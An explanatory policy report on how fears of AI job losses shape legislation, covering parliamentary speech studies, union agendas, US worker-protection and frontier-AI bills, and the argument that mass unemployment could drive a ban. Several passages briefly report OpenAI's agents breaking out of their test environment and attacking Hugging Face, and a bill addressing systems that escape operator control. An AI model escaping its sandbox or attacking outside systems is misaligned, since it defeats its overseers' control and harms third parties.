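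The model also recorded whether a speaker described AI as a threat to work, an opportunity or both, and gave each speech up to two labels for the speaker's proposals. The researchers did not tell it the speaker's party. As a check, a researcher coded 538 speeches by hand, and the model agreed on whether a speech concerned AI and work in 97.8% of cases. Agreement fell to 85.8% on 190 difficult speeches that the researchers had chosen for a second person to code. Agreement was somewhat lower on the proposals than on the topic, but still good.

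Across all the proposals, the shares were:

- enablement and investment, such as subsidies for firms that adopt AI: 55.2%
- regulation and restriction: 21.8%
- training: 20.6%
- compensation, such as unemployment insurance or shorter working hours: 2.3%

Compensation would look less rare under a wider definition than Chueri and Törnberg's. They count training separately, whereas Trade Adjustment Assistance pays for retraining. A little under half of their training category concerned reskilling employees, and the rest concerned schools, research and AI specialists. Counting the reskilling as compensation would raise compensation's share from 2.3% to about 12%, still far below enablement.

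Parties differed less in how often they discussed AI and work than in what they said about it.

| Party family | Usual view of AI's effect on work | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat, in about nine out of ten speeches with a clear view | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | More often threat than opportunity | Evenly split between restriction and enablement |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Enablement and investment |
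| Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats and radical right | Opportunity, in roughly 80–86% of speeches with a clear view | Enablement and investment |

The radical right's support for enablement is surprising because earlier researchers repeatedly found that workers whose jobs machines might take are more likely to vote for radical right parties. A warehouse worker who votes that way partly because he fears robots may therefore elect someone who wants companies to adopt AI faster. Parties in government also favoured enablement more than parties in opposition did, even after Chueri and Törnberg accounted for ideology. So a party that warned about AI in opposition might become less worried once in office, although their comparison can't establish that.

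The 21.8% covers proposals for workplace safeguards, limits on surveillance, a say for workers, taxes on robots and moratoria, so it does not measure support for limiting frontier AI. A call for fewer cameras in warehouses counts the same as a call to halt AI development. In an exploratory analysis, Chueri and Törnberg divided the category into four topics. The largest was copyright and the protection of creative work, at 36.1%. Safeguards against displacement made up 27.2% of the category, or about 6% of all proposals. The other two were regulation designed not to hinder innovation and rules on how employers use algorithms to manage people. None of the four topics was a limit on building more capable models. Proposals for such limits were probably rare in these speeches, though a rough sorting by topic could have hidden a few.

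The study also left out speeches that called for a halt because AI might escape human control, unless the speaker also mentioned work. It covered only lower houses, so it missed the US Senate, where Sanders introduced his moratorium bill. It ended in April 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before most of the American bills on compensation. The 33 parliaments were those whose records Chueri and Törnberg could obtain, not a random sample. Speeches also don't commit politicians to act, and many who promise retraining never vote to fund it.

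### The AFL-CIO's agenda

American unions describe the danger in stronger terms than most parliaments do. In April 2026 Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, called AI the "single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime", but her proposals were much milder. According to Broadband Breakfast, she called the labour movement "not anti-technology" but "anti-greed" and wanted AI to help workers instead of replacing them.

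The AFL-CIO published its AI principles in October 2025, and Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican, urged President Trump to adopt them. According to FedScoop's *Federal AI policy needs labor-centric approach, lawmakers tell White House*, the two men asked for collective bargaining over AI, openness about how employers use it, fair notice, retraining and human judgment in decisions. The federation also wanted guarantees against layoffs or pay cuts caused by AI and a ban on automating decisions to hire, fire or discipline people, according to The Straits Times' *AI job loss scare looms over American politics* (2026).

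None of the measures on the list would restrict what laboratories build. Retraining is a form of compensation, and nearly all the others would limit deployment or help workers negotiate such limits.

Unions can obtain some of these limits without a new law. In May 2026, after journalists belonging to the NewsGuild won an arbitration case, Politico's owner had to shut down two AI tools that had produced reports full of errors without editorial review. National Nurses United, which also endorsed the data centre moratorium, insists that hospitals introduce no technology affecting patient care without the union's approval. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a 30 November brief by the Economic Policy Institute and the AFL-CIO's technology institute, recommends bills such as the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form unions and bargain. Such bills would help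 most where unions are weak, because workers at a non-union translation agency, for example, have no union contract to enforce.

### The worker-protection bills

Members of Congress have introduced several bills on AI and jobs. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* described most of them in October 2026. The table also includes Sanders's proposal for a public wealth fund, which The Straits Times describes.

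| Bill | What it would do | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (2025) | Make large companies and federal agencies report layoffs connected with AI | Information only |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (2026) | Tax AI companies on the tokens their models process and spend the money on creating jobs | Compensation, with a small effect on deployment |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act (2026) | Tax AI use, digital advertising and excess profits, partly to retrain workers | Compensation, with a small effect on deployment |
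| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act (2026) | Lengthen unemployment benefits when unemployment is high and retrain displaced workers | Compensation |
| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (2026) | Take a one-time tax of 50% of AI companies' stock, payable in shares, for a public fund | Compensation, with a possible route to development limits |

The reporting bill, sponsored by Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, has the widest political support. It sets no limits, but it could reduce the dispute over causes by giving the Department of Labor regular data. The data would still depend on employers' explanations. Employers can also count the people they dismiss much more easily than the people they would have hired without AI, and the Stanford results suggest that the second group matters more.

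A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. If an agency paid $2,000 a year for AI that did the work of a translator earning $50,000, even a token tax that doubled the price would leave the AI $46,000 cheaper. The tax would not save the translator's job, though the revenue might fund another one. It could change an employer's decision where AI costs nearly as much as a worker. Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs would raise the rate as unemployment rises, making AI more expensive when more people need work. The tax would also leave AI laboratories with less money for training, but a company that could attract investors could continue training.

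Senator Ron Wyden's unemployment bill would have little effect in the near term. It would provide benefits for 52 weeks, twice the usual maximum, once unemployment reached 8.5%, more than double November's rate. Unemployment insurance also ordinarily goes to people who have lost a job, so longer benefits would not help graduates who had never found one unless Congress widened eligibility.

The bill to create Sanders's fund is the only one in the table that might affect what the laboratories decide to build. The government would receive voting shares and seats on the companies' boards, which it could use to block decisions it considered harmful, such as a decision to start a training run. But the fund would also pay dividends to the public, so the government would lose money by slowing down the companies it partly owned. President Trump has also shown interest in public stakes in AI companies,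 but his aim is to make Americans like AI better by letting them benefit from its success, rather than to slow the companies down.

### Why the fear stops at the employer

Job losses from AI are more geographically spread out than those from factory closures were, The Straits Times points out. There is still some geographic pattern. A Brookings study it cites found that 62 of the 100 American counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024. But many of those counties are large cities, where a few thousand unfilled office jobs would not empty the main street. They are also home to many of the programmers and data scientists who benefit from AI.

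Unions are badly placed to speak for the people for whom the evidence of harm is strongest. They represent workers who already have jobs, while the Stanford economists found that the damage fell mainly on young people whom employers did not hire. A guarantee against layoffs protects a union's members but not graduates looking for work. It might even make it harder for them to find jobs, because an employer that can't dismiss anyone has another reason not to hire. Graduates who are turned down may also never learn which employers used AI instead of filling the post.

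The dispute over causes gives politicians a reason to wait. A young programmer can blame AI, but her representative can point to Fairlie and Wu, high interest rates or an unemployment rate of 4%. It is hard to demand that the government restrict a whole industry for harm that economists can't yet confirm. Workers don't need that proof to demand that a human approve every dismissal, because such a rule would be popular even if no one had yet lost a job to AI.

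Employers are also easier for unions to target than AI laboratories. The journalists at Politico could act because their union had a contract with the company, but they have no contract with a laboratory. A union would also struggle to show its members how a training cap had helped them, since the benefit would be that some future tools were never built. The AFL-CIO has another reason not to target the laboratories, which is that its building trades want the data centres.

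Some workers fear machines that nobody has deployed yet. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. Restrictions on today's office software would not help him, and a cap on training general-purpose models might not either, because a company could develop a driving system separately with much less computing power. A law requiring a human driver in every truck would protect him more directly. The Teamsters, the main truck drivers' union, have asked for something close to that in California. The legislature there passed bills requiring human safety operators in heavy driverless trucks, but the governor vetoed them in 2023 and 2024.

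Workers who now fear what employers will do with AI could come to fear the laboratories that build it if rules for employers failed. A contract can stop a newspaper from replacing its own staff with AI, but it can't stop a new competitor with no staff from producing the same articles more cheaply. If that happened in many industries at once, workers would have more reason to want the models themselves stopped, as some campaigners for a ban hope they will. Most affected workers have not yet obtained the rules for employers that they have asked for.

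## The argument that job losses could bring about an international ban

Workers who can't stop employers from replacing them might turn against the laboratories that build the models. In *Automation and its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) argue that labour movements, angered by sudden mass unemployment, could push governments into an enforceable international ban on frontier AI research. They propose this political strategy mainly to reduce existential risk, here the danger that AI destroys humanity, rather than to save jobs. They think workers could supply the political force that people worried about extinction lack. Their "ban" could also be a moratorium that gives researchers time to make AI safe.

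### Accidents as warnings

They were answering *AI Survival Stories* (2025), a paper in the same journal by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne. The paper sorts the ways humanity could survive very powerful AI into four groups. Progress might stop for technical reasons, people might ban dangerous research, AI systems might turn out to have harmless goals, or people might keep control of systems with harmful goals. Cappelen and his colleagues suspect that ordinary safety work makes a ban less likely, because preventing small accidents leaves the public with little visible harm to object to. They argue that it might be better to let some accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban.

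Sterri and Skjelbred agree that a ban needs visible harm, but they doubt that accidents will cause the right amount of it. If an AI system killed a few people, its makers could call the failure a glitch and promise to fix it. After an accident that nearly killed everyone, it might be too late to act. There might also be no warning, since a dangerous system could behave well until it was too powerful to stop. They find it hard to justify making serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary.

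The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a partial test of the accident theory. It helped produce voluntary measures but no legal limit on development. The damage was minimal, so the episode is weak evidence of how governments would react to deaths. Still, it did more to bring development limits into American politics than job losses had by December.

### The steps from layoffs to a ban

The alternative that Sterri and Skjelbred propose depends on four claims:

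1. AI will displace a large number of workers quickly.
2. Those workers will be angry and will see themselves as victims of the same event.
3. Labour movements will organise this anger across borders.
4. Their pressure will win an enforceable ban on frontier research, and not only on the use of AI.

Even if each step had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have only a 24% chance.

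The first claim rests on the time workers need to find new jobs, which is longer if their skills have become obsolete. Sterri and Skjelbred add a psychological effect they call anticipatory helplessness. For example, a translator might not retrain as a bookkeeper if she expects AI to be doing the bookkeeping by the time she qualifies.

They expect the anger to spread beyond unions, to small businesses and employers' organisations that also face ruin. Companies could not dismiss mass unemployment as a glitch. Many people might then conclude that the safest course was to freeze AI before it threatened more jobs. The freeze would also protect humanity from more dangerous models, even if most of its supporters had never thought about extinction.

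The argument requires job losses to be sudden. If displacement is slow, new industries can absorb some of the workers, and governments can calm the rest with small concessions. Workers who lose their jobs one at a time may also blame themselves for failing to learn new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore conclude that, in the short run, people who want a ban might have to support faster automation and oppose labour protections, taxes on AI use and a basic income, because workers "need to feel the pain" before they will mobilise.

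### How sudden the shock would have to be

The faster AI displaces workers, the more unemployment rises. Suppose AI displaces 10 million American workers and each takes six months to find another job. Over ten years, about 83,000 people a month would lose their jobs, and about 500,000 of them would be out of work at any time. That is 0.3% of a labour force of roughly 170 million. If it all happened in one year, 833,000 people a month would lose their jobs, and after six months about 5 million of them, or 3% of the labour force, would be out of work. Starting from November's rate of 4.0%, unemployment would rise to 4.3% in the slow case and about 7% in the fast one. The fast case would probably be worse, because so many people would be competing for the same vacancies.

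The evidence up to December 2026 fits the slow case better, with young people struggling to get hired but no wave of layoffs. A graduate who never gets an interview is an example of the isolated worker who blames herself.

A smaller shock might be enough to start a political crisis. Jordan Schneider, who hosts the podcast ChinaTalk, thinks it would take only one industry or region losing jobs very quickly. He gave accountants as an example, since everybody knows one. His guest Anton Leicht, a fellow at Carnegie who writes about AI politics, agreed. He thought young office workers would attract more sympathy than displaced steelworkers in their fifties had, because so many parents want office careers for their children.

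But if the crisis were confined to one profession, such as accounting, it would probably produce a law to protect that profession. Leicht expects many professions to lobby for rules reserving their own work for humans. They would then compete for exemptions instead of joining a common campaign. Sterri and Skjelbred fear that slow displacement would cause this kind of splintering.

### Whether anger leads to organisation

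The best direct evidence on the second claim goes against it. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a multi-country study, tested how people respond to competing political messages about the economic effects of AI and automation. Unlike the information about automation in Baobao Zhang's experiments, the messages changed people's policy preferences in the expected directions. But they also made people less willing to take political action and less likely to support the more extreme petitions. The researchers suggest that a technology with such uncertain effects may not polarise people as earlier economic shocks did. However, hearing a message about AI is very different from losing a job to it, so the study is weaker evidence of how people would respond to a real wave of layoffs.

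The anger that does exist also tends to be scattered. *AI populism's warning shots*, a commentator's newsletter, describes individual attempts to keep AI out, such as residents fighting a local data centre and artists trying to identify colleagues who use AI. Its most extreme example is the violence directed at Sam Altman. The people involved may all dislike AI without belonging to the same organisation or making the same demand.

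Labour movements have sometimes organised across borders successfully. Since the late 1940s, the International Transport Workers' Federation has campaigned against shipowners who register their ships in countries with weak labour laws. Dockworkers have supported seafarers by refusing to handle ships that lack a union agreement. Unions helped negotiate the Maritime Labour Convention of 2006, a treaty on seafarers' pay and conditions that took effect in 2013. Countries that have ratified it can inspect foreign ships in their ports, including ships from countries that haven't.

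So unions can help to win an enforceable treaty, but seafarers had two advantages that translators lack. Many shipowners also wanted common standards, so that rivals could not undercut them, and dockworkers could hold a ship in port. A translator who strikes may only encourage her employer to use more AI. The workers best placed to obstruct frontier AI are those who build and power the data centres, and in the United States their unions are campaigning against a halt.

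### What workers won against earlier machines

Sterri and Skjelbred cite the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, as an example of the anger they mean. The Yorkshire croppers are a good test of what such anger can achieve. They were skilled men who finished woollen cloth by raising its surface and trimming it with heavy hand shears. Two machines, the gig mill and the shearing frame, could do most of this work with far fewer people.

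The croppers first petitioned Parliament to enforce a sixteenth-century statute against gig mills, as E. P. Thompson recounts in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963). Parliament suspended the old rules on the woollen trade instead, and repealed them in 1809. In 1812 the croppers began attacking mills. The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808, as Eric Hobsbawm points out in *The Machine Breakers* (1952). Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the authorities hanged seventeen men at York in January 1813.

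According to figures Thompson cites, Yorkshire had 72 gig mills by 1817, up from 5 in 1806. Of its 3,378 croppers, 1,170 had no work and another 1,445 had only part-time work. The machines spread even though the loss of work was severe and the workers were angry and well organised.

Machine breakers sometimes succeeded. In 1830 farm labourers in southern England destroyed hundreds of threshing machines, and Hobsbawm and George Rudé found in *Captain Swing* (1969) that farmers were slow to bring them back. The labourers had in effect imposed a local limit on deployment, but they did not stop anyone from designing better machines and had little reason to try.

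Nineteenth-century labourers could not vote or legally form unions for much of this period, so their defeats may be weak evidence about workers today. Leicht's *AI Policy & Labor Politics* traces a longer line from the Luddites through the trade unions to the British Labour Party. But the party was founded in 1900, almost ninety years after the first Luddite attacks, and no Labour government has banned the invention of a labour-saving machine.

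American dockworkers had far more power when shipping containers threatened their jobs. The West Coast union could close every major port on that coast. In 1960, as Marc Levinson describes in *The Box* (2006), it agreed to let employers bring in machines and change how the men worked. In return, employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for early retirement and guaranteed wages, and promised not to lay off the union's registered members. The East Coast union has taken a harder line, and the contract its members ratified in 2025 keeps a ban on fully automated terminals. Both unions bargained over money and the use of machines on their own docks.

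### Why workers might stop at a ban on use

These cases are a problem for the fourth claim, because Sterri and Skjelbred think a deployment ban could make matters worse. Investors could keep funding research while they waited for the ban to end or worked to overturn it. Each improvement in the models would make lifting the ban more tempting. When a government gave in, employers would suddenly have access to far more capable AI that few people had tested in ordinary use. Unemployment could then rise much faster than if companies had adopted each model as it appeared.

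Leicht still expects voters to ask for a deployment ban. He told Schneider that 10% unemployment would definitely lead to a pause on deployment, but not necessarily on development. He thinks people would be frightened mainly because AI was suddenly everywhere, and a government could respond by stopping companies from using it. Laboratories might then keep their best models for internal use and continue to build better ones.

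Politicians would also have more familiar measures to choose from. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs: Politics without Policy*, predicts that without workable new ideas they will adapt old ones, for example by copying the rules against automation in ports, breaking up technology companies or raising tariffs. None of these would be a limit on AI development. He doubts they would solve the problem, but they would let politicians claim to have acted before the next election.

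The danger of a sudden release gives workers their own reason to care about research. A union leader could tell members that a deployment ban would only postpone their layoffs and make them worse. But to be persuaded, a receptionist who has just lost her job would have to care about a model that doesn't exist yet, when she could ask the government to keep hotels from using the one that replaced her. The argument might persuade more people after one deployment ban had failed.

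### The price of an alliance for safety advocates

Sterri and Skjelbred assume that people worried about extinction could steer the campaign towards research. Leicht saw early in 2025 that these advocates would have to decide how to deal with threatened workers. He predicted that jobs could crowd out other questions about AI, because voters notice layoffs among people they know, job security influences how they vote, and parties have long experience of promising jobs. A minister who called a press conference about dangerous models might face questions only about unemployment. He described three options for safety advocates:

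- **Join the workers and firms that AI threatens.** This would bring in many more supporters for a slowdown. Safety advocates had already sought help from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA for SB-1047, a California safety bill. But officials who favour AI might stop listening to them.
- **Join the people who want to build AI quickly.** Many safety advocates share their belief that AI could transform the world for the better, and these people had influence in Washington. But if voters turned against AI, a new government might throw out the safety agenda too.
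- **Stay out of the fight.** Advocates could offer technical proposals to both sides. But no party might be willing to pay the political price of an expensive measure such as a slowdown, and a few organisations that took sides could make the others look partisan.

He did not recommend any of them at the time. Sterri and Skjelbred's strategy is an extreme version of the alliance with workers, and Leicht's later essays weaken the case for that alliance.

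In *AI & Jobs: Enter Populism?* (August 2025), Leicht called it a mistake to count on job losses to create support for strong AI regulation. Republicans, for instance, could promise blue-collar jobs in AI infrastructure instead. A month later, his *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* warned that a mass movement built partly on fear for jobs would escape its founders' control. Members would rally around simple, fixed demands, while experts keep changing their minds about which safety rules would work. Opponents could also claim that wealthy donors had manufactured the public's concern. Leicht preferred small groups with narrow causes, such as artists defending their copyright.

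By March 2026 some politicians were calling for a halt, but Leicht argued in *Press Play To Continue* that they might get the wrong kind. Lobbies concerned with jobs and the environment are larger than those concerned with extinction, so the larger lobbies would win when the two disagreed. The resulting law might restrict the use of AI but not what laboratories do with models internally. Politicians facing an election would also pass a national moratorium first and leave an international treaty for later. Leicht thinks this could be worse than no moratorium, because money, chips and researchers would eventually gather in countries that had not joined.

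*contra leicht on ai pauses*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes much of this. One commenter there pointed out that the Sanders bill already restricts chip exports, which seems to contradict the idea that a populist coalition would neglect the international side. But Leicht had discussed that provision and thought it would fail as chip production moved to other countries. The bill also hasn't gone through the bargaining he describes, so it is weak evidence of what a majority would agree to.

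Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* agrees with Leicht that safety is "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. Sanders spoke at length about extinction when he and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill, while she did not. But Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, thinks that relying on experts to win strong rules may be naive, and that popular anger may be the only way to get extinction onto the agenda. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, also in Transformer, argues that the field may need a broader base to get what it wants.

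The disagreement depends largely on what experts can achieve without a mass movement. In the ChinaTalk interview, Leicht said that senior officials' alarm about hacking could be enough to produce good safety policy. The September White House accord partly supports him, because officials acted without waiting for a wave of unemployment. But Hashim could reply that the accord does not limit anyone's training. Neither approach had produced a federal limit on development by December.

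### The ethics and secrecy of the strategy

Sterri and Skjelbred admit that their strategy is, at the very least, ethically dubious, but they think it is better than letting accidents happen. Business ethicists usually accept that a firm may replace workers with machines if it follows basic procedures, such as giving notice, partly because automation makes almost everyone richer in the long run. Using accidents seems to Sterri and Skjelbred closer to terrorism, because it relies on harm to frighten people into supporting a cause.

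Their defence justifies allowing automation better than it justifies making its effects more painful. A firm that replaces its translators with software normally does so to save money. Someone who opposes unemployment benefits so that the translators will become angry is using their suffering as a means, much as Cappelen and his colleagues would use accidents. The promise of long-run gains is also weaker than usual, since the campaign is meant to stop AI before many of those gains arrive. The translators might still benefit if the ban prevented extinction, but they never agreed to suffer for that benefit.

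The strategy could also increase the risks it is meant to reduce. Sterri and Skjelbred name three ways this might happen:

- Unemployed people with technical skills might be readier to use AI for an atrocity.
- Economic turmoil could bring authoritarian governments to power, which would make an international ban harder to negotiate.
- Greater tension between countries could make nuclear war or an engineered pandemic more likely.

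The shock therefore has to be large enough to mobilise workers but not so large that it causes chaos. Supporters of this argument think there is room to speed up for now, because businesses have been slow to adopt AI even though it can already do part of many office jobs. But nobody has a reliable way to stop at the right point. An extra million unemployed might lead to a stronger union campaign in one country and an authoritarian government in another.

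Workers would also have little reason to trust leaders who had helped to put them out of work. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that some safety advocates could push for faster automation while others built an alliance with unions, but they leave open whether the two groups could coordinate secretly. To simplify their analysis, they treat the people who work on AI safety almost as a single agent who follows the plan, but one disillusioned member could expose it. The plan has also been published, so an opponent could quote it against any union that accepted help from safety advocates.

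### Whether the backlash would come in time

In their final section, Sterri and Skjelbred consider the objection that the backlash may come too late. Companies face many obstacles in replacing workers with AI, while laboratories face fewer in building a dangerous model, so a model could threaten humanity before employers had automated enough work to provoke a revolt.

Proponents of this argument reply that frontier models require enormous investment and that investors want evidence of profit, so laboratories must keep releasing products that businesses will pay for. On this view, rapid automation would probably come before the most dangerous models. Anthropic's accounts offer some support, since its revenue has grown with the computing it buys. But revenue can grow for a long time without mass layoffs, as Anthropic's did in 2026, and OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment before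 any such layoffs happened. Investors may also fund years of research because they expect profits later.

The reply is hard to reconcile with Sterri and Skjelbred's case against a deployment ban, where they worry that investors would keep funding research while they waited for the ban to end. If investors are that patient, laboratories could build dangerous models before most workers noticed any effect. If investors instead need steady sales, a broad ban on selling AI would deprive research of money, and a deployment limit might work better than Sterri and Skjelbred think. A narrow rule, such as one requiring a manager to approve dismissals, would leave most sales in place and so do little to slow research.

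The last difficulty Sterri and Skjelbred consider is the effect of a worker-led ban on safety research. If the ban lasted for decades, the public might distrust all AI research, and governments might forbid even the work needed to make AI safe, for fear that it would lead back to systems that replace people. Sterri and Skjelbred hope that labour movements would learn to distinguish safety research from research on such systems. Safety research could then continue until the ban could be lifted without risking extinction or mass unemployment.

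Workers and safety advocates would probably disagree about when to lift a ban. A safe model could still replace translators, so proof of its safety would give them no reason to support lifting the ban. Schneider told Leicht that a pause adopted to protect jobs would never end.

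## Is it jobs that stop the United States from limiting frontier AI?

Congress had not limited frontier AI development by early December 2026. If concern about jobs were the main reason, the people able to block a limit would warn of job losses, unions would lobby against it, and limits would fail most often in places where many people build AI. The American rejection of the Kyoto Protocol fits this pattern fairly well. Senators mentioned job losses in their resolution, the Mine Workers campaigned against the treaty for years, and representatives of places with high emissions were later less likely to vote for climate limits.

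Politicians who cite jobs when they oppose a limit on frontier AI may have other motives. A senator who wants to please a donor, for example, might talk about electricians' jobs instead. But protecting jobs is popular, so a senator who is worried about them has no reason to hide it. If opponents of a limit rarely mention jobs, then jobs are probably not their main concern.

### The bills on frontier development

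U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI revealed the attack on Hugging Face. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the cap in Scher and colleagues' treaty. Developers could still legally train such models, but they would have to publish information about the models' risks and report serious safety incidents. The larger companies would also need independent audits.

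The bill could limit development through emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk would have to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The procedure has three steps:

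1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The company normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first.
2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.

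An order could therefore stop a training run for about four and a half months before the first renewal. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the danger had passed, so the power would not work as a permanent cap.

The bill would also take some power away from federal and state governments. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states could not impose their own new reporting, auditing or disclosure duties on developers for such risks.

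The largest companies could raise economic arguments in their audits. Auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the company might count jobs and growth among those benefits. The bill does not require the Secretary to weigh them before issuing an emergency order.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down the systems they offer to customers. If a system caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, or escaped its operator's control, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to turn it off. The bill limits deployment but gives the Secretary no express power over training, so a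 company could obey a shutdown order while training a successor.

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, went much further on 23 September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently forbid anyone to develop superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

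Sanders and Casar seem to have narrowed their permanent ban on superintelligence before they introduced it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary released with their first announcement, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Their later press release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that exceeds human performance in most fields. Under the later wording, a model that only equalled people would fall outside the permanent ban unless it could also overpower humanity, though the temporary pause could still stop its development.

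None of the three bills appears to have reached a vote by early December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced. By mid-November it had 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). By 1 December Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. On 4 December the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress on what a law should contain. All pending bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

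### Where the unions stand on these bills

The sponsors' announcements of the three bills name no union on either side. The table lists the supporters they do name.

| Bill | Power over development | Named supporters outside Congress |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Temporary suspension in an emergency | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None stated | Five advocacy groups |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | Employees of AI companies, and outside experts |

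The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) lists groups such as ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. Supporters of the Sanders and Casar bill include a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). So some people who build AI for a living publicly supported the strictest bill, even though it could eliminate their jobs.

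Building trades unions have little reason to fight the FRONTIER Act or the Kill Switch Act, because an electrician would probably keep wiring a data centre throughout a 90-day order against one model. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill could cost him more, since companies with no new models to train might build fewer data centres. But his union may have seen no need to campaign against a bill that was very unlikely to pass. It had already campaigned against bans on data centre construction, which would stop his work directly, and Sanders's moratorium bill had not left committee.

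Unions can also lobby in private, so their absence from the announcements doesn't prove they were neutral, but that absence contrasts with the Mine Workers' long public campaign against Kyoto.

### What the opponents say

President Trump is the most important opponent because he can veto any bill. His most prominent argument is the race with China. According to Roll Call, he told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead. The Associated Press reports that he sees the industry as driving the stock market, and he has also dismissed the danger as a hoax. Sanders told the Associated Press (in an interview carried by the Los Angeles Times) that he thought Trump was "mainly concerned about the economic implications of a slowdown". None of these arguments is specifically about jobs. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of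 the House, said in September only that Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN.

Trump comes closer to the subject when he defends data centres. Cohen's *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* (2026) reports him saying that only communities that wanted to be "backwards and poor" would resist them. Days after the midterms, he threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad, which suggests that he wants the construction and its jobs at home. But both remarks concern where companies build, and a government could limit training without banning data centres.

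Each objection would need a different answer.

| Objection to a development limit | What might answer it |
|---|---|
| China would overtake the United States | China accepts a similar limit |
| Growth and share prices would fall | Investors expect the limit to be short or mild |
| The danger is not real | A serious accident or better evidence |
| People who build AI would lose their jobs | Other work or compensation |

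The objections can strengthen one another. Someone who thinks the danger is a hoax will reject a limit that eliminates even a few jobs, because he sees no benefit in it. Others might take the danger seriously and accept the same losses, but still worry about China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the AI industry, opposed a mandatory national pause without an international agreement.

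The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act evidently expected objections about competition. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), they promised to preserve American leadership and avoid slowing innovation, but did not mention employment. If they had feared a fight with the building trades, they would probably have promised that construction could continue.

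Congress's plans for chip exports also suggest that China matters more than jobs. On 29 October, The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Lau and colleagues report that Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, both supported adding restrictions on chip sales to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Nvidia would lose customers and some chip-making jobs might disappear, yet leaders of both parties were willing to restrict sales. However, Nvidia might lose few jobs if it could sell the same chips to American buyers, which weakens the comparison.

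California came closer than Congress to regulating frontier development. In 2024 its legislature passed SB-1047, which would have required developers of the largest models, before training them, to write a safety plan and have a way to shut the model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his main objection was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost rather than the risks of how people used them. The veto is more consistent with concern about driving away an important industry than with concern about any particular group of workers.

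### Growth is a larger stake than employment

AI investment contributes far more to economic growth than to employment. The economist Jason Furman calculated in September 2025 that investment in computers, other information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of American GDP but accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of that year. Without it, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1%. His categories include ordinary office software, but the AI boom drove much of the increase.

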